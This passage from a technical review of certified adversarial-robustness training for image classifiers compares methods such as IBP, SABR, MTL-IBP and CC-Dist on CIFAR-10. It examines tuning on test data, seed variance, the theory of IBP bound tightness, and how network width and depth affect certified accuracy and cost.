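| CROWN-IBP | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | +8.73 / +3.83 |
| SABR | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | +2.29 / +0.83 |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | +1.05 / +0.13 |

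CROWN-IBP improved far more than the others, but tuning may not be the only reason. *CTBENCH* uses the faster version of CROWN-IBP, which bounds the loss directly, while Kaulen and colleagues used the slower one because it generally did better on CIFAR-10. The two studies therefore differed in both training bounds and settings, so it is impossible to tell how much of the 3.83-point improvement came from each.

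The code itself probably contributed little. When Kaulen and colleagues trained MTL-IBP in their own library with the originally published settings, it reached 80.04% clean accuracy, compared with the published 80.11%. They also used batches of 512 images instead of the usual 128, although their early experiments suggested that large batches make certified training worse.

They then estimated which settings had mattered most. The best IBP networks kept more weight on clean images than earlier work had. SABR benefited from a slower rise in the budget, and MTL-IBP from more initial epochs on clean images. They also compared their MTL-IBP front with a simpler search that kept the original settings and tried 20 values of $\alpha$. Measured with CROWN, the full search was competitive with the simpler one at 2/255 and in places better.

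The next table shows how MTL-IBP's lead in certified accuracy changed under the different rules. For the retuned networks, it uses the highest certified accuracy that Kaulen and colleagues list for each method.

| MTL-IBP's lead over | Original publications | CTBENCH, one seed | CTBENCH, three seeds | Retuned |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP | 10.39 | 8.42 | 8.68 | 8.55 |
| CROWN-IBP | 9.27 | 7.30 | 7.31 | 3.60 |
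| SABR | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.10 |

MTL-IBP's lead over IBP hardly changes once both methods have had some tuning and a complete verifier, but most of its lead over CROWN-IBP disappears. Its lead over SABR was never more than one percentage point, and in De Palma's repeated runs SABR was ahead, averaging 63.54% against 63.21% for MTL-IBP. These results do not show that either SABR or MTL-IBP certifies more images.

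### Tuning on the test images

A test set estimates how well a network will do on new images only if nobody has used it to choose the network. Kaulen and colleagues used the test set to choose their settings. They call this practice "clearly problematic" but followed it to keep their results comparable with earlier work, including *CTBENCH*.

Every score includes some luck, so choosing the highest score favours lucky networks. If ten settings are equally good and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the best score will be about 0.46 points too high on average. With a hundred such settings, the excess would be about 0.75 points. Real searches also include many settings too poor to score highest, so 300 trials inflate the best score less than 300 equally good settings would.

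Luck with the seed also inflates some reported results. Mao and colleagues tuned with a single seed, and for four of their six methods the reported certified accuracy is higher than the average over three seeds, by 0.67 points for IBP, 0.42 for CROWN-IBP, 0.41 for MTL-IBP and 0.25 for STAPS. The reported accuracies for SABR and TAPS are slightly below their averages.

To see how much tuning on the test set mattered, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search, choosing settings on a held-out 20% of the training images and then measuring the chosen networks on the test set. At 2/255, the new front was strictly worse than the old one for every method. They concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance.

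That conclusion is probably right, but the comparison may exaggerate the size of the problem. Setting aside 10,000 images leaves only 40,000 for training, unless the final networks train on all 50,000. A smaller training set alone could lower the scores.

Tuning on the test set raises the scores of nearly all published methods, so it distorts comparisons between them less than it distorts the scores. It still favours methods whose developers tried more settings, because a network picked as the best of 300 trials is more likely to have scored well partly by chance than one trained with settings from an earlier paper.

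### How much identical runs differ

Two runs with the same settings but different seeds produce different networks. In *CTBENCH*, the standard deviation of certified accuracy at 2/255 ranged from 0.09 points for TAPS to 0.68 for IBP. Each standard deviation comes from only three runs, so it is a rough estimate.

De Palma's six runs give a better estimate for CC-Dist. They average 64.43%, and the 95% confidence interval for that average is ±0.24 points. Single runs vary more than the average does. Their standard deviation is between 0.2 and 0.3 points, so a seventh run would probably score between 63.8% and 65.1%.

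The teacher adds 0.92 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.6 to 1.2 points, which we estimate from the intervals for CC-Dist and CC-IBP. This gain persists across repeated training runs in De Palma's code, but it is less than a tenth of MTL-IBP's original lead over IBP.

Kaulen and colleagues retrained each network from their Pareto fronts with three seeds. Some of these networks dominated others when the results were averaged over seeds, so the original fronts had included lucky runs. The largest standard deviation was 0.5 points, which is why they set their threshold for a significant difference at half a point.

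That threshold is low for comparing two single runs, because both vary. If the standard deviation is 0.3 points, two runs of the same method will differ by more than 0.5 points about a quarter of the time. A difference would have to exceed about 0.8 points to be significant at the usual 5% level, or about 1.4 points if the standard deviation is 0.5.

Variation can be much larger in other settings. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and ten to detect frost in images of the surface of Mars. Within each group, the networks differed only in their seeds. Le and Cao stopped training when test accuracy reached a set level, then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 100 test images with a limit of five minutes per image.

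On MNIST, the standard deviation of clean accuracy was only 0.057 points, but certified accuracy at a budget of 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points. On the Mars images, the largest standard deviation was 11.8 points. Le and Cao compared these values with the improvements reported in eleven papers, including the one that introduced SABR, and concluded that such improvements were probably unconvincing.

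Le and Cao used ordinary training, with no attacks or bounds in the loss, so their networks are a poor guide to CNN7 at 2/255. They also tested budgets at which verification goes from mostly succeeding to mostly failing. On MNIST, average certified accuracy fell from 81.6% at a budget of 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. When certified accuracy falls this quickly, a network that is slightly easier to verify is certified on many more images.

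Certified training varies far less, even on the same dataset. Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 on MNIST for budgets of 0.1 and 0.3, which are at least 14 times as large as 0.007, and no method had a standard deviation above 0.21 points. The variation measured directly on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 is also small, below 0.7 points. A certified network might vary more if its training put so little weight on bounds that many of its proofs barely finished within the time limit.

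Le and Cao also checked whether networks that scored well on some images scored well on others. They split the 100 images into halves and correlated the networks' scores on the two halves. On MNIST the correlation was at least 0.966, so some networks were consistently easier to verify. On the Mars images it was as low as 0.311. Picking the best seed therefore works on some datasets but not others.

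### The sampling error of the test set

Even a single fixed network has an uncertain score, because another 10,000 images of the same kind would give a slightly different result. If a network's true certified accuracy is $p$ and the test set has $n$ images, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a certified accuracy of 65% is 0.48 points with 10,000 images and 2.1 points with 500, so the 95% intervals are about ±0.9 and ±4.2 points. A score from 500 images can show that a student is far easier to verify than its teacher, but it can't distinguish between the methods on the Pareto front.

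The formula also assumes that the images are a random sample, but the first 500 in a file may not be. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma's first CC-Dist network has a certified accuracy of 64.4% on the first 500 images and 64.60% on all of them. On the reduced ImageNet images, certified accuracy is 5.6% on the first 500, while the six-run average for the full test set is 14.12%. The gap is more than five standard errors, so those 500 images must be harder than average.

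Two networks tested on the same images can be compared more precisely. A test set that happens to contain many difficult images lowers both scores, so much of the sampling error cancels out. Mao and colleagues counted how many of their six certified training methods could certify each CIFAR-10 image at 2/255:

| Methods that certify the image | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
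| Images observed | 2,350 | 653 | 520 | 564 | 708 | 894 | 4,311 |
| Images expected if independent | 35 | 330 | 1,296 | 2,704 | 3,163 | 1,965 | 507 |

All six methods agree on two-thirds of the images. We can calculate from these counts that a pair of networks disagrees on 1,509 images on average.

When two networks are tested on the same $n$ images, the difference in their certified accuracies depends only on the images where they disagree. If A certifies $b$ images that B does not, and B certifies $c$ images that A does not, the difference is $(b-c)/n$. When this difference is small, its standard error is about $\sqrt{b+c}/n$. With 1,509 disagreements, the standard error is 0.39 points, compared with about 0.67 points if the networks were tested on separate sets of images.

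Networks with similar training probably disagree on fewer images. Suppose A certifies 50 more images than B, a lead of half a point. If they disagree on 1,500 images, the lead is 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance. If they disagree on only 400, it is 2.5 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence. We can't work out the number of disagreements from the two percentages alone, so a paired comparison needs each network's list of certified images.

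A paired comparison only shows which of two trained networks is better, and retraining with another seed could reverse the result. To compare the training methods, researchers also need several runs of each.

### The disagreement over CC-Dist

The copy of CC-Dist that Melis and colleagues trained reached 59.80% certified accuracy, 4.63 points below De Palma's six-run average. That gap is at least 15 times the standard deviation of his runs, so an unlucky seed cannot plausibly explain it.

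The cause is probably in the training, since the verifier is not a likely explanation either. Mao and colleagues ran both MN-BaB and De Palma's verifier, OVAL, on a network trained for 2/255. Both verifiers certified 6,436 images, and only 15 images had a proof from one but not the other. Melis and colleagues used a third program, alpha-beta-CROWN, but allowed more time per image than De Palma did.

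Their results for three benchmarks show what changed. Each cell gives the score of De Palma's first network, followed by that of the copy:

| Benchmark | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Certified (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 81.55, 81.04 | 70.71, 69.97 | 64.60, 59.80 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 55.13, 54.32 | 36.80, 35.69 | 35.52, 34.55 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 43.78, 43.79 | 32.30, 32.66 | 27.88, 23.57 |

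The TinyImageNet copy matches the original in clean and AutoAttack accuracy, but its certified accuracy is more than four points lower. CIFAR-10 at 2/255 shows the same pattern.

Melis and colleagues read the result as evidence for AD-CERT. They gave both methods the same teacher, library, verifier and training settings, so that only the form of distillation differed. AD-CERT's certified accuracy was 5.40 points higher at 2/255 and was also higher on the other two benchmarks. Melis and colleagues report a similar trend with other teachers, which makes it less likely that one unsuitable teacher caused the gap.

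The comparison may understate CC-Dist, because using the same settings for two methods doesn't tune them equally well. Melis and colleagues used AD-CERT's settings and teacher, whereas De Palma had chosen a teacher that suited CC-Dist. CROWN-IBP's large gain from its own search shows how misleading it can be to judge a method by settings that don't suit it.

The scores fit this second reading better. At 2/255, the copy of CC-Dist has higher clean and AutoAttack accuracy than AD-CERT but is harder to verify. This is what happens when the bounds have too little weight or the teacher has too much influence, so a larger $\alpha$ or a smaller $\gamma$ might recover much of the lost certified accuracy. Melis and colleagues instead suggest that CC-Dist may constrain the student too strongly, because bounds enter both parts of its loss. But too strong a constraint normally lowers clean accuracy and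 makes a network easier to verify.

The 5.40 points are therefore a poor estimate of AD-CERT's advantage, but they do show that CC-Dist can lose a lot of certified accuracy in another setup.

When each method uses its own setup, AD-CERT's 65.08% is 0.65 points above CC-Dist's average. AD-CERT's result comes from one run and lies near the top of the range expected for a seventh CC-Dist run. AD-CERT may well certify slightly more images, but a fair test would give both methods the same number of tuning trials, include the choice of teacher in the search, and train each method's best settings several times.

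## What happens when the network is made wider or deeper?

Most of the scores compared so far come from the standard CNN7, so they don't show whether a larger network would do better. Mao and colleagues tested wider and deeper networks at 2/255. Doubling the number of filters raised certified accuracy by 0.3 to 1.2 points, depending on the training method. With IBP training, networks with more than seven layers fit even the training images less well. They attribute the difference to IBP's bounds loosening much faster with depth than with width.

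### Measuring how loose IBP's bounds are

Mao and colleagues measure looseness with a ratio they call tightness. They take the smallest box that contains every output the network can produce for the allowed inputs, and divide its size by the size of the box IBP computes. A tightness of 1 means IBP is exact, and a value near 0 means IBP's box is far too large.

The smallest box is too hard to compute for most ReLU networks, so their theory starts with linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no ReLUs. If the layers have weight matrices $W_1, \dots, W_L$ and every input can move by $\varepsilon$, the radii of the two boxes are

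$$r^* = |W_L \cdots W_1|\,\varepsilon\mathbf{1}, \qquad r_{\text{IBP}} = |W_L| \cdots |W_1|\,\varepsilon\mathbf{1},$$

where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. The first formula multiplies the matrices before taking absolute values, so positive and negative terms can cancel. IBP takes absolute values at every layer, so nothing cancels.

A network with two inputs shows the effect. Let

$$W_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

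The hidden neurons compute $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, and the output is their sum, $2x_1$. The output can therefore change by at most $2\varepsilon$. IBP gives each hidden neuron a radius of $2\varepsilon$ and adds them to get $4\varepsilon$, because it doesn't account for $x_2$ cancelling. The tightness is $2\varepsilon/4\varepsilon = 1/2$.

IBP is exact on a two-layer linear network only if all paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. A path runs through one hidden neuron, and its value is the product of the two weights along it. Here both paths from $x_1$ have value 1, but the paths from $x_2$ have values 1 and −1. Changing the −1 in $W_1$ to 1 would make IBP exact, but the network would then compute $2x_1 + 2x_2$ instead of $2x_1$.

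This condition rules out many functions. Suppose a two-layer linear network has $d$ inputs, $d$ outputs and no zero weights. The combined matrix $W_2W_1$ has $d^2$ signs, but if IBP is exact, only $2d - 1$ of them can vary independently. With $d = 10$, that is 19 signs out of 100. Training that pushes tightness close to 1 therefore restricts the network severely, which helps explain why plain IBP training lowers clean accuracy so much.

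IBP's box can change size without changing in tightness. Doubling all the weights in one layer doubles both boxes, so their ratio stays the same. The starting weights from Shi and colleagues therefore limit the size of IBP's ranges without making them more accurate.

For ReLU networks, Mao and colleagues use a local version of the ratio. If the budget is small enough, every ReLU stays on or stays off around a given image, so the network is linear there and the two formulas apply once the inactive neurons are removed. At 2/255 some ReLUs switch, so the local value is an approximation. They compared it with exact values from mixed-integer programming, a slow optimisation method, on a small three-layer network for CIFAR-10. The error was below 0.3% with adversarial training, while with IBP training the local value was about 1.2% too high. Both errors are much smaller than the differences between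 training methods.

### Tightness before training

Training starts from random weights, and random weights make IBP very loose. Mao and colleagues proved this for a two-layer linear network whose weights are independent draws from normal distributions with mean zero. If the hidden layer has $n$ neurons, the expected size of the smallest box divided by the expected size of IBP's box is

$$\tau(n) = \frac{\sqrt{\pi}\;\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n+1}{2}\big)}{n\,\Gamma\big(\tfrac{n}{2}\big)} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2n}},$$

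where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Between each input and output there are $n$ paths. IBP adds their absolute values, so its radius grows in proportion to $n$. In the network itself the paths have random signs and largely cancel, so the true radius grows only with $\sqrt{n}$.

With 500 hidden neurons, about as many as in CNN7's first linear layer, $\tau$ is 0.056, so IBP's box is about 18 times as wide as the tightest possible box. $\tau$ doesn't depend on the spread of the random weights, so starting with smaller weights doesn't raise it.

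Depth has a stronger effect. For a linear network with $L$ layers whose narrowest hidden layer has $n_{\min}$ neurons,

$$\tau \le \tau(n_{\min})^{\lfloor L/2 \rfloor},$$

where $\lfloor L/2 \rfloor$ is half the number of layers, rounded down. We can calculate this upper limit for two widths:

| Layers | Limit with 500 neurons per layer | Limit with 1,000 neurons per layer |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.040 |
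| 4 | 0.0031 | 0.0016 |
| 6 | 0.00018 | 0.00006 |

In a six-layer network, doubling the width lowers the limit by a factor of 2.8, while adding two layers lowers it by a factor of about 18.

ReLU networks follow the same pattern as linear ones, though the numbers differ. A two-layer ReLU network is about $\sqrt{2}$ times as tight as a linear one of the same width, because roughly half of its neurons are off and half as many paths remain. Mao and colleagues also measured untrained versions of CNN7 on CIFAR-10. As their theory predicts, tightness fell exponentially with depth but only polynomially with width.

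### Tightness after training

Mao and colleagues also studied how IBP training tightens its own bounds. Let $R(\varepsilon)$ be the average loss computed from IBP's bounds, and $R(0)$ the average loss on unaltered images. The difference between them is the extra loss that comes from the bounds. For linear networks, they proved that

$$\big\langle \nabla_\theta\big(R(\varepsilon) - R(0)\big),\; \nabla_\theta \tau \big\rangle \le 0.$$

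The gradients of the extra loss and of tightness never point in broadly the same direction, so a small gradient descent step on the extra loss doesn't reduce tightness.

This theorem relies on strong assumptions. Input values must lie between −1 and 1, and tightness must be the same for every pair of input and output. A change in the weights must also have a much larger relative effect on IBP's radius than on the true radius. The required ratio between the two effects depends on $M$, the largest true radius of any output per unit of $\varepsilon$. If $M$ is 10, a ratio of 41 is enough for the proof. Real networks may not meet these conditions, so experiments are better evidence that training raises tightness.

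Mao and colleagues compared five training methods at 2/255 on a four-layer convolutional network from earlier work. They took the accuracies for COLT and IBP-R from earlier publications:

| Training method | Tightness | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Adversarial (PGD) | 0.001 | 81.2% | not given |
| COLT | 0.009 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
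| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

Clean accuracy falls steadily as tightness rises. Certified accuracy is highest at a tightness of only 0.033, where IBP's box is about 30 times too wide. A complete verifier can evidently handle that much looseness, but adversarial training leaves 30 times as much again.

Another theorem explains why a trained network may still need wide layers. Suppose the images lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions, although each one consists of $d$ numbers. A linear layer with $k$ neurons can then compress every image, and the next layer can restore it exactly. But if the $k$-dimensional space has a random orientation and $d$ is very large, IBP's radius grows by a factor of about $2k/\pi$ on average, and even the smallest possible box grows by about $\sqrt{2k/\pi}$. For $k = 100$, these factors are about 64 and 8. A layer with $d$ neurons could copy the image instead,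 and neither box would grow.

For CIFAR-10, $d$ is 3,072. The theorem shows only that a narrow layer can enlarge IBP's box even when it loses no information about any single image. It doesn't set a minimum width for a classifier, which only has to tell ten classes apart, not reconstruct the image.

### Deeper and wider networks on the training images

To see how size affects IBP training itself, Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers for a budget of 2/255 and measured the share of training images that IBP could certify. This share shows how well a network fits images it has already seen, but it is weak evidence of how well the network does on new ones.

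The score rose with depth up to seven layers and then fell. More layers should let a network represent more functions, so a lack of capacity can't easily explain the fall. Tightness dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose again. Mao and colleagues conclude that in deeper networks IBP training has to restrict the weights more strongly to make up for the looseness that depth adds.

The rise in tightness supports this explanation, but another possible cause is that very deep networks without shortcut connections are often hard to train, even on unaltered images. The experiment used only IBP training, and the study describes a single training schedule for CIFAR-10. A longer schedule or different starting weights might help a 13-layer network more than a seven-layer one.

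Widening had a different effect. Mao and colleagues trained versions of CNN7 with 0.5 to 16 times the standard width, again with IBP. Each increase in width raised the certified share of the training images, but the gains shrank and tightness fell gradually. A proof doesn't need exact bounds, so a wider network can probably fit more images even though its bounds are looser.

The widest of these networks has about 370 million parameters, nearly 22 times as many as the standard network, and 3.7 million ReLUs, assuming its first linear layer keeps 512 neurons, as in the wide CNN7. Even at that size, width did not worsen the fit.

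In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022), Wang and colleagues proved that IBP training of a sufficiently wide two-layer network reaches the best possible training loss with high probability, provided the budget is also small. In their tests on MNIST digits, widths of up to 80,000 neurons did not remove the training error at a large budget, so width alone does not guarantee that IBP training will fit its training images.

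### Test accuracy of the wide CNN7

On the CIFAR-10 test images, Mao and colleagues compared the standard CNN7 only with a version twice as wide. They verified both with MN-BaB, allowing up to 1,000 seconds per image. The scores for the wide network are the three "width study" results in the table of published pairs.

| Method at 2/255 | Clean, standard | Clean, wide | Change | Certified, standard | Certified, wide | Change |
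|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP | 67.93% | 68.06% | +0.13 | 55.85% | 56.18% | +0.33 |
| IBP-R | 78.43% | 80.46% | +2.03 | 60.87% | 62.03% | +1.16 |
| SABR | 79.24% | 79.89% | +0.65 | 62.84% | 63.28% | +0.44 |

With wider networks, clean and certified accuracy both rose for every method. IBP-R, which uses bounds only as a penalty, gained the most.

The wide CNN7 doubles the filters in every convolution but keeps 512 neurons in the first linear layer. It has about 35.2 million parameters, 2.05 times as many as the standard network, so the gain per doubling is almost the same whether we count width or parameters. The 18 million extra parameters increase the number of certified test images by 33 for IBP, 116 for IBP-R and 44 for SABR, or 1.8, 6.4 and 2.4 images per million extra parameters.

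#### Are the gains larger than chance?

Each score in the table comes from one network, and the differences between scores are about as large as those between repeated runs. For IBP, certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.68 points across the three seeds in *CTBENCH*, twice the gain of 0.33 points. The standard SABR scores are identical to those in the original SABR publication, so Mao and colleagues probably reused them instead of training again.

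Repeated runs by De Palma provide a better baseline for two of the methods. He trained the standard CNN7 four times with each:

| Method | Standard, average of four runs (clean / certified) | Wide, one run (clean / certified) | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| IBP-R | 79.55% / 60.84% | 80.46% / 62.03% | +0.91 / +1.19 |
| SABR | 79.38% / 63.54% | 79.89% / 63.28% | +0.51 / −0.26 |

Against this baseline, the wide SABR network no longer has higher certified accuracy. The IBP-R gain in clean accuracy shrinks by more than half but is still much larger than the variation between his runs. The gain in certified accuracy is less certain because the 95% confidence interval for his IBP-R average is ±0.70 points, which suggests a fifth run of the standard network might reach 62%. The two studies also used different code, settings and verifiers, so width may not be the only cause of these differences.

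The other datasets make the case for width stronger. On TinyImageNet at 1/255, Mao and colleagues tested three widths:

| Width | IBP, clean / certified | SABR, clean / certified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Half | 24.47% / 18.76% | 27.56% / 20.54% |
| Standard | 25.33% / 19.46% | 28.63% / 21.21% |
| Double | 25.40% / 19.92% | 28.97% / 21.36% |

Certified accuracy rose at every step, but the second doubling added less than the first. For SABR, the gain fell from 0.67 to 0.15 points. On MNIST, networks four times as wide gained 0.09 to 0.47 points of certified accuracy.

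In Mao and colleagues' results, certified accuracy rose in 12 of 13 comparisons across the three datasets, counting each widening separately. The exception was IBP on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, where it fell from 34.17% to 33.98%, although they write that width improved certified accuracy in every setting. This consistency is better evidence that width helps than any single gain, but it doesn't establish how large the benefit is at 2/255.

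The gains from larger networks are small, but they have been described as similar in size to several years of progress in training methods. That comparison holds for the small steps since SABR, but not for the much larger improvement from combining attacks with bounds. For SABR, retuning the standard CNN7 improved both certified and clean accuracy more than widening the network did.

#### Small networks gain much more

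A network that starts out much smaller can benefit far more from width. Mao and colleagues trained fully connected networks with six hidden layers on MNIST at a budget of 0.1:

| Neurons per hidden layer | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 85.70% | 67.71% | 0.871 |
| 200 | 88.42% | 73.77% | 0.857 |
| 400 | 90.31% | 79.89% | 0.803 |

Each doubling of width added about six points of certified accuracy, while tightness fell only slightly. A standard CNN7 trained with IBP already certifies 98.10% of images on the same task, which leaves less than two points to gain. Extra width therefore helps a network that is too small for its task much more than it helps CNN7.

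Comparing CNN7 with the four-layer network at 2/255 suggests that the training method matters too. The standard CNN7's certified accuracy is 4.5 points higher than the four-layer network's with IBP and 5.1 points higher with SABR, but 1.1 points lower with IBP-R. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because the two designs differ in more than depth and Mao and colleagues gave the verifier only 200 seconds per image for the smaller IBP and SABR networks. Still, the IBP-R results show that a small network trained with light use of bounds can match a much larger one on certified accuracy. The four-layer network certifies 62.0% of images and the wide CNN7 certifies 62.03%, though the wide CNN7 has higher clean accuracy, at 80.46% compared with 78.2%.

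### Five networks with separate tuning

A larger network may need different training settings, so a fair comparison should tune each size separately. Kaulen and colleagues did this in 2026 for five networks at 2/255, searching each for unbeaten trade-offs between clean and certified accuracy. The networks were the standard CNN7, which has five convolutions, its narrow and wide variants, CNN5, which has three convolutions, and CNN9, which has seven.

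We can calculate their sizes from the layer descriptions, with approximate values for CNN9:

| Network | Parameters | ReLUs |
|---|---:|---:|
| CNN5 | 4.3 million | 90,624 |
| Narrow CNN7 | 8.5 million | 115,200 |
| Standard CNN7 | 17.2 million | 229,888 |
| CNN9 | about 17.4 million | about 300,000 |
| Wide CNN7 | 35.2 million | 459,264 |

CNN9 has only slightly more parameters than the standard CNN7, because the first linear layer holds nearly all of them in both networks. But it has many more ReLUs, so comparing only parameter counts would miss most of what depth adds.

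Kaulen and colleagues then combined the results from all five networks into one Pareto front for each training method. The wide CNN7 did very well across the whole range of trade-offs, which supports the earlier finding that width helps. However, smaller networks also appeared on the fronts:

- For SABR, the standard CNN7 supplies more than half of the front, especially the part with high certified accuracy.
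- For MTL-IBP, the front includes three standard CNN7 networks and one CNN5.
- For CROWN-IBP, the front includes one CNN5.
- For IBP, the front includes one standard CNN7, with a trade-off similar to those of the wide networks.

They don't name CNN9 or the narrow CNN7 among these contributors. CNN9's absence is consistent with the finding that seven layers are enough, this time on test images and with methods other than plain IBP.

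The SABR result is harder to reconcile with a general advantage for width. Chance may explain part of it, because a lucky run of the standard network could easily outscore an equally good wide one.

The time limit may also have favoured smaller networks, as Kaulen and colleagues acknowledge. To save computing time, they verified the additional networks with a limit of 300 seconds per image instead of 1,000. They list 1,000 seconds for the standard CNN7, so it may have had more than three times as long as the others, unless they shortened its runs for this comparison. Extra time helps most on images that need many splits, and networks with more ReLUs probably have more of these. With equal and longer limits, the wide CNN7 might make up more of SABR's front.

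They call the experiment preliminary, but it is the fairest test of size at 2/255 because every network had its own search. It suggests that the wide CNN7 is a good default, but the best size depends on the training method and the desired balance between certified and clean accuracy.

De Palma also reports that CC-Dist works on a different architecture and with an activation function other than ReLU, so the benefit of a robust teacher is not limited to CNN7. De Palma was testing whether the method carries over to other designs, so the results don't show what a wider or deeper student would gain.

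### What a larger network costs

#### Training time

The searches by Kaulen and colleagues give measured costs for all five networks. The table shows the total hours each search took. They include training every candidate and running incomplete verifiers on it:

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN5 | 63 | 135 | 111 | 114 |
| Narrow CNN7 | 75 | 211 | 173 | 182 |
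| Standard CNN7 | 96 | 318 | 227 | 237 |
| CNN9 | 141 | 435 | 336 | 340 |
| Wide CNN7 | 164 | 624 | 400 | 409 |

Doubling the width multiplied the time by 1.7 to 2.0, and adding two layers multiplied it by 1.4 to 1.5. Doubling the width roughly quadruples the multiplications in most convolutions, because each layer has twice as many inputs and outputs. The measured increase in time is smaller, probably because wide layers use a GPU more efficiently. The settings found by the searches, such as the number of attack steps, also differed between networks, so the ratios are approximate.

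#### Memory

We can estimate the minimum memory for training from the layer sizes. The Adam optimiser keeps four numbers for each parameter: the weight, its gradient and two running averages. At four bytes per number, this comes to about 275 megabytes for the standard CNN7 and 563 megabytes for the wide one.

Training also must store the values of the neurons until it has computed the gradients. MTL-IBP needs at least three numbers per neuron, one for the attacked image and two for the ends of IBP's range. With batches of 128 images, this takes about 350 megabytes for the standard network and 700 for the wide one. Real programs use several times more because they also keep intermediate results within each layer. Even so, a data-centre GPU with tens of gigabytes of memory has ample room for the wide CNN7.

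Memory matters more during verification, because branch-and-bound handles many cases at once. Kaulen and colleagues set the number of simultaneous cases as high as their GPUs allowed, which was 1,024 for CNN5 and for the narrow and standard CNN7, but only 512 for CNN9 and the wide CNN7. Each case also took more computation on these two larger networks.

#### Unstable ReLUs and verification time

A ReLU is unstable if it can switch between active and inactive within the perturbation ball. Mao and colleagues cite earlier work which found that about 1% of neurons are unstable in typical certified networks. At that rate, CNN5 would have about 900 unstable ReLUs per image, the standard CNN7 about 2,300 and the wide CNN7 about 4,600. These numbers are only rough estimates, because the share depends on training and probably on width.

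The measured verification times rise far less than in the worst case, where every additional unstable ReLU doubles the number of cases. With the 300-second limit, Kaulen and colleagues report the following average times per image, in seconds:

| Network | IBP | CROWN-IBP | SABR | MTL-IBP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CNN5 | 2.2 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 9.3 |
| Narrow CNN7 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 14.0 | 16.6 |
| CNN9 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 18.9 | 13.6 |
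| Wide CNN7 | 4.7 | 8.8 | 21.4 | 14.0 |

The wide CNN7 has four times as many ReLUs as the narrow one. Its average verification time is 1.9 times as long for IBP and 1.5 times as long for SABR, but shorter for MTL-IBP. Verification time grows less than the number of ReLUs mainly because the verifier rarely has to split every unstable ReLU. The time limit also lowers the averages, because an image that would need an hour counts as only 300 seconds. The search may also have selected wide MTL-IBP networks that are easier to verify.

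The standard CNN7 is missing from this table because its published times were measured with a 1,000-second limit. Its totals at 100 and 1,000 seconds suggest that, with a 300-second limit, it would average 16 to 22 seconds per image for MTL-IBP and 17 to 22 seconds for SABR. The wide network averages 14.0 seconds for MTL-IBP, which is below the estimated range, and 21.4 seconds for SABR, which is near the top. Doubling the width therefore seems to have added little to average verification time under this limit, although it may have left more images undecided.

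A larger teacher would add no verification work, because only the student needs to be verified. In his CC-Dist experiments, De Palma found it beneficial to give the teacher the same CNN7 architecture as the student, but he hopes that suitably trained teachers with greater capacity will improve the results further.

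## Is network capacity what limits certified accuracy?

Doubling the width of CNN7 raised certified accuracy by about one point at most, and an adversarially trained CNN7 is much more accurate than a certified one with the same 17.2 million parameters. Both results suggest that a shortage of neurons isn't the main limit. But a network may need extra neurons to be both accurate and easy to verify, and theory suggests that some networks do.

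### The cost of provability at a fixed size

In both AD-CERT and CC-Dist, the teacher and student are standard CNN7 networks, but only the student trains on IBP bounds. The table shows how much accuracy the student loses relative to the teacher, with results from Melis and colleagues for AD-CERT and from De Palma for CC-Dist.

| At 2/255 | AD-CERT | CC-Dist |
|---|---:|---:|
| Teacher, clean accuracy | 88.67% | 88.23% |
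| Teacher, AutoAttack accuracy | 72.41% | 73.26% |
| Student, clean accuracy | 79.21% | 81.55% |
| Student, AutoAttack accuracy | 68.39% | 70.71% |
| Student, certified accuracy | 65.08% | 64.60% |
| Loss of clean accuracy | 9.46 points | 6.68 points |
| Loss of AutoAttack accuracy | 4.02 points | 2.55 points |
| Student's attack survivors without a proof | 3.31 points | 6.11 points |

The last two rows add up to the gap between the teacher's AutoAttack accuracy and the student's certified accuracy, which is 7.33 points for AD-CERT and 8.66 for CC-Dist. Adding the loss of clean accuracy would count some errors twice, because an image that the student misclassifies lowers both the student's clean accuracy and its AutoAttack accuracy.

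More than half of the lost clean accuracy contributed little to robustness. AutoAttack breaks 1,626 of the images that the AD-CERT teacher classifies correctly and 1,082 of those the student classifies correctly. The net loss of 9.46 points therefore consists of 5.44 points of correct answers that the attack could overturn and 4.02 points that withstood it.

The two methods also make different trade-offs between accuracy and provability. CC-Dist keeps more of its teacher's accuracy, but it leaves almost twice as many images that withstand the attack but aren't proved robust. Better verification could prove some of those images robust, but it could not recover the accuracy lost in training.

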